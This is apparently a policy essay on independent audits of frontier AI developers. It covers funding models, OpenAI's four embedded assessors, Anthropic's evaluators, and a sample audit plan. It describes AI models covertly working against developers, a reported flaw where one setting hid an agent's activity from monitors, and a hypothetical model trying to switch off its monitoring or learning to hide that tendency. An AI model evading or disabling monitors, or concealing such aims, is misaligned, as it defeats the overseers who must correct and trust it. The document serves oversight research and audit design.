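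A lead auditor can use all five, but a track record will help her more in judging a penetration tester than an expert on loss of control, who has no comparable record. Agreement among experts can also mislead her. If ten researchers learned their views from the same small group, hearing from the tenth adds little to hearing from the first.

The generalist can also create her own evidence. Before the tests begin, she can ask the virologist to write down which results would change their mind, which makes a bad result harder to explain away later. She can mix a few protocols with known errors in with the model's answers and see whether the virologist catches them. She can also pick a few findings at random and trace each back to the raw data, which takes audit skill but little biology.

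None of this would reveal a question that the specialist never considered. An easy partial remedy is to ask each specialist what she would examine with another month, then ask a different specialist to review the answer.

### Who chooses and pays

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that frontier companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns. A new way of paying auditors would loosen only some of that control. It would also affect how competent they are:

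| Who chooses and pays | Effect on independence | Effect on competence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | A strict auditor can lose the next contract | The developer knows which skills it needs and can pay for them quickly, but may prefer an auditor who misses things |
| A pooled industry fund | No single developer can drop a strict auditor, though the industry still supplies the money | Steady income lets small evaluators train specialists, but the fund needs experts of its own to choose well |
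| The state assigns an auditor | Developers can't shop around, though officials may face political pressure | Depends on whether officials can match the auditor to the question |
| An insurer, under compulsory insurance | An insurer that trusts a lenient auditor may lose money | The insurer has a reason to find able assessors, mainly for harms it can price |

Apollo Research, among others, wants developers to pay a market price for audits. Stein and colleagues rate auditors chosen by developers as flexible but lenient, because those auditors want to be hired again.

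Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay assessors. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10–50 million. By Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates, even the lower figure would cover a year's audit at the third assurance level. Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate between companies after a set period. Rotation weakens friendships between auditors and staff, but each new team has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning. They want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, which raises doubts about the fund's independence because the Forum is the developers' own industry body.

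The Gujarat experiment is good evidence for assigning auditors, but those auditors all had similar qualifications. If a state picked at random from all AI auditors, an accounting firm could end up testing whether a model gives help with viruses. The state would have to choose from auditors accredited for the particular question, and for some questions there might be only two. Stein and colleagues also note that public bodies hire outside auditors through inflexible tendering, which is a problem when developers release new models every few months.

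Koivula and Tlaie describe a precedent for the compulsory insurance that AI Frontiers favours. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first TÜV. Boilers suited this arrangement because they exploded often enough for people to learn which inspections worked. Koivula and Tlaie see a role for insurers in AI too, but they point out that AI's risks may be global and systemic, and that insurance would need clear liability laws.

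All four arrangements also depend on access to the developer's models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that developers decide who may examine their models and how, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. A state-assigned auditor would achieve little if the developer could deny her access.

### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

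On 22 September 2026, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these include time to fix problems before publication. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November give each assessor a different task. The table draws on OpenAI's terms, as thezvi quotes them, and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

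| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Two reports, including the questions it couldn't assess |
| Goodfire | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training | Its own interpretability platform, used inside OpenAI | Findings as the work progresses |
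| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures the company's own tests may have missed | Versions of the model saved during training, records of its behaviour, and monitoring records | Its findings, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, for six weeks from early December | One report, on released models only |

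This is mostly the design with separate auditors for separate questions. But the questions are closely related, and the work of Apollo, METR and Transluce may overlap enough for each to catch some of what the others miss.

Apollo Research will test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that no model attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo knows the subject well and, according to its *Scheming research*, had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage by July. The claim about internal use also depends on whether OpenAI's records are complete, which is something auditors are trained to check.

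OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff in advance. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least see what Transluce couldn't examine. Disputes can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

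The most serious restriction bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. An unreleased model accounted for about 95% of the agents in July's attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, the public would not learn of it, although the committee would.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the Apollo team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

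OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Making assessors wait before they can work for a company they assessed protects their independence. Some senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before accepting pay from a bank they have supervised. Assessors can also be required to wait before joining a competitor, which protects the developer's secrets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests this mainly for that reason. A cooling-off period that covered every frontier developer would serve both purposes, but it would also make the job less attractive to the people METR already struggles to hire. Transluce's published terms let OpenAI screen Transluce's staff for conflicts but don't mention a cooling-off period.

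Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies its computing power, equipment and workspace. It will describe its working conditions using the AEF-1 standard. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 can't prevent a developer from using future access as leverage, and that it lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The objection about access applies here because Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, the details of which are still open.

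### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wants to quietly withdraw. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, stresses that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate.

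OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. ITPro reports that OpenAI also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord.

The critics are right that this falls short of the promise. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. But the assessors will see more than outside testers usually have, and thezvi, who also thinks OpenAI has missed its commitment, welcomes the choice of assessors. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks are far from that, but even an evaluator's first weeks inside a company can be productive. In March 2026, one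 METR employee spent three weeks testing the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. METR found that changing one setting disguised an agent's activity so that the monitors mostly ignored it. METR thought this flaw would be hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

### What the pilot leaves out

The pilot mainly addresses one of the six audit questions set out earlier, whether models pursue aims that their developer didn't intend. None of the four assignments covers help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks, theft of the weights, harm to users' mental health, or whether managers followed OpenAI's safety framework.

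OpenAI does use outside specialists elsewhere, such as in external tests of GPT-5's laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity. But those were tests of a model, and a biologist who runs one doesn't learn what happened to her warning. Charnock and colleagues also begin with internal AI use, because they consider the risk urgent and hard to assess from outside. They expect broader assessments to need several organisations that together have the expertise.

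### Anthropic's arrangements since September

Anthropic has given one generalist, METR, much deeper access, close to that of the company's own risk assessors. It also uses Accenture and SecureBio.

On paper, Anthropic draws on a wider range of outside expertise than OpenAI's pilot does. METR contributes expertise in AI evaluation and SecureBio in biology. Accenture may add skill at examining organisations, but that depends on whom it sends, because its evaluators come through its AI business, Faculty. SecureBio has only the lowest tier of access, so if Anthropic's managers misread a biology result, METR is better placed to see it happen, even though it is less able than SecureBio to recognise the mistake.

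Both developers still choose their evaluators and can redact what they publish. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's autumn report, so the evaluator's deeper access hasn't yet given readers much more to check.

### Staffing an audit of one claim

Suppose a developer claims that a new model is safe to release under its framework, which sets four conditions. With its safeguards on, the model must not give a beginner substantial help in making a virus. It must not be able to break into a well-defended network by itself. Criminals must not be able to steal its weights. The developer must also have found no sign of unintended aims after a proper search. The claim also implies that the developer followed its own procedure, so the audit has five parts.

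A team of 11 could do the work in eight weeks, though that may be too small, since Stein and colleagues estimate up to a dozen auditors for one threat.

| Role | Who fills it | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor | A trained auditor who has worked among model testers for several years | Plans the audit, checks that records are complete, and writes and signs the opinion |
| Three model testers | Staff of an AI evaluator | Elicit the model's full ability, with safeguards on and off |
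| Virologist | A university scientist who has never advised the developer | Writes and grades the laboratory problems |
| Offensive security specialist | Someone who attacks networks for a living | Judges whether the test network is realistic, and watches the agents during each run |
| Penetration tester | An employee of a security firm that didn't build the developer's systems | Tries to steal a dummy file stored with the weights |
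| Training expert | A former employee of another developer, with no shares in either company | Looks in the training records for problems that the developer has merely hidden |
| Two more testers | Staff of a second AI evaluator | Search for unintended aims without seeing the other team's results |
| Reviewer | An experienced auditor who does no other work on the audit | Challenges the opinion before the lead signs it |

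A government institute runs the most dangerous virology tests, and the lead assesses its work as she would any specialist's.

1. **Week 1.** The lead agrees access and publication terms with the developer in writing. She compiles a list of model versions from server logs. Each specialist records what result would count against the claim, before seeing the developer's results.
2. **Weeks 2 to 5.** The teams test the model and the company's security while the lead interviews staff and traces who approved each decision. Before every hacking run, somebody confirms that the test machines can't reach the internet.
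3. **Week 6.** The specialists present their findings to one another, and the lead looks for risks that fall between them.
4. **Week 7.** The developer corrects factual errors and asks for redactions. It can't ask for a different conclusion.
5. **Week 8.** The reviewer questions the lead and the specialists, and the lead signs.

The specialists will sometimes disagree. Suppose the second evaluator sees the model try to switch off its monitoring in 3 of 200 runs, or 1.5%, while the main team sees no attempts in 100 runs. Both results can be correct, since if the true rate is 1.5%, a team has a 22% chance of seeing no attempts in 100 runs (0.985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22). The lead orders more runs and doesn't have to decide which team is better. If there is no time for more runs, the developer's claim counts as unproven, because the developer has to support it.

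A disagreement about values needs different treatment. The virologist may consider a model's advice "substantial help" when a model tester doesn't, even though both accept the same test results. If the framework doesn't define the phrase, more testing won't settle the matter. The lead reports both readings, says whether the claim holds under each, and lets the developer's board say which it meant. Any specialist may attach a signed dissent, from which the lead and the developer may remove only details that would help someone cause harm.

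Financial auditors can give a clean opinion, a qualified one that makes an exception, an adverse one, or none if they lack the evidence. The lead has fewer options because the framework requires every condition to hold. Suppose further runs confirm that the model sometimes tries to switch off its monitoring. The developer retrains it and the behaviour disappears, but the training expert can't tell whether the model has lost the tendency or only learned to hide it. The lead can report that the evidence supports the other four parts of the claim, but she can't give even a qualified opinion that the model is safe to release under the framework.

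If she is 95% confident in each of the five parts and her errors are independent, she should be only about 77% confident in the whole claim (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

Each specialist signs the section she wrote, and the lead signs and is responsible for the whole opinion. The report lists who worked on it, who paid them, their conflicts of interest and any access the developer refused. It also identifies the exact version of the model and its safeguards. If an engineer loosens a filter the following week, the opinion no longer covers the product customers are using.
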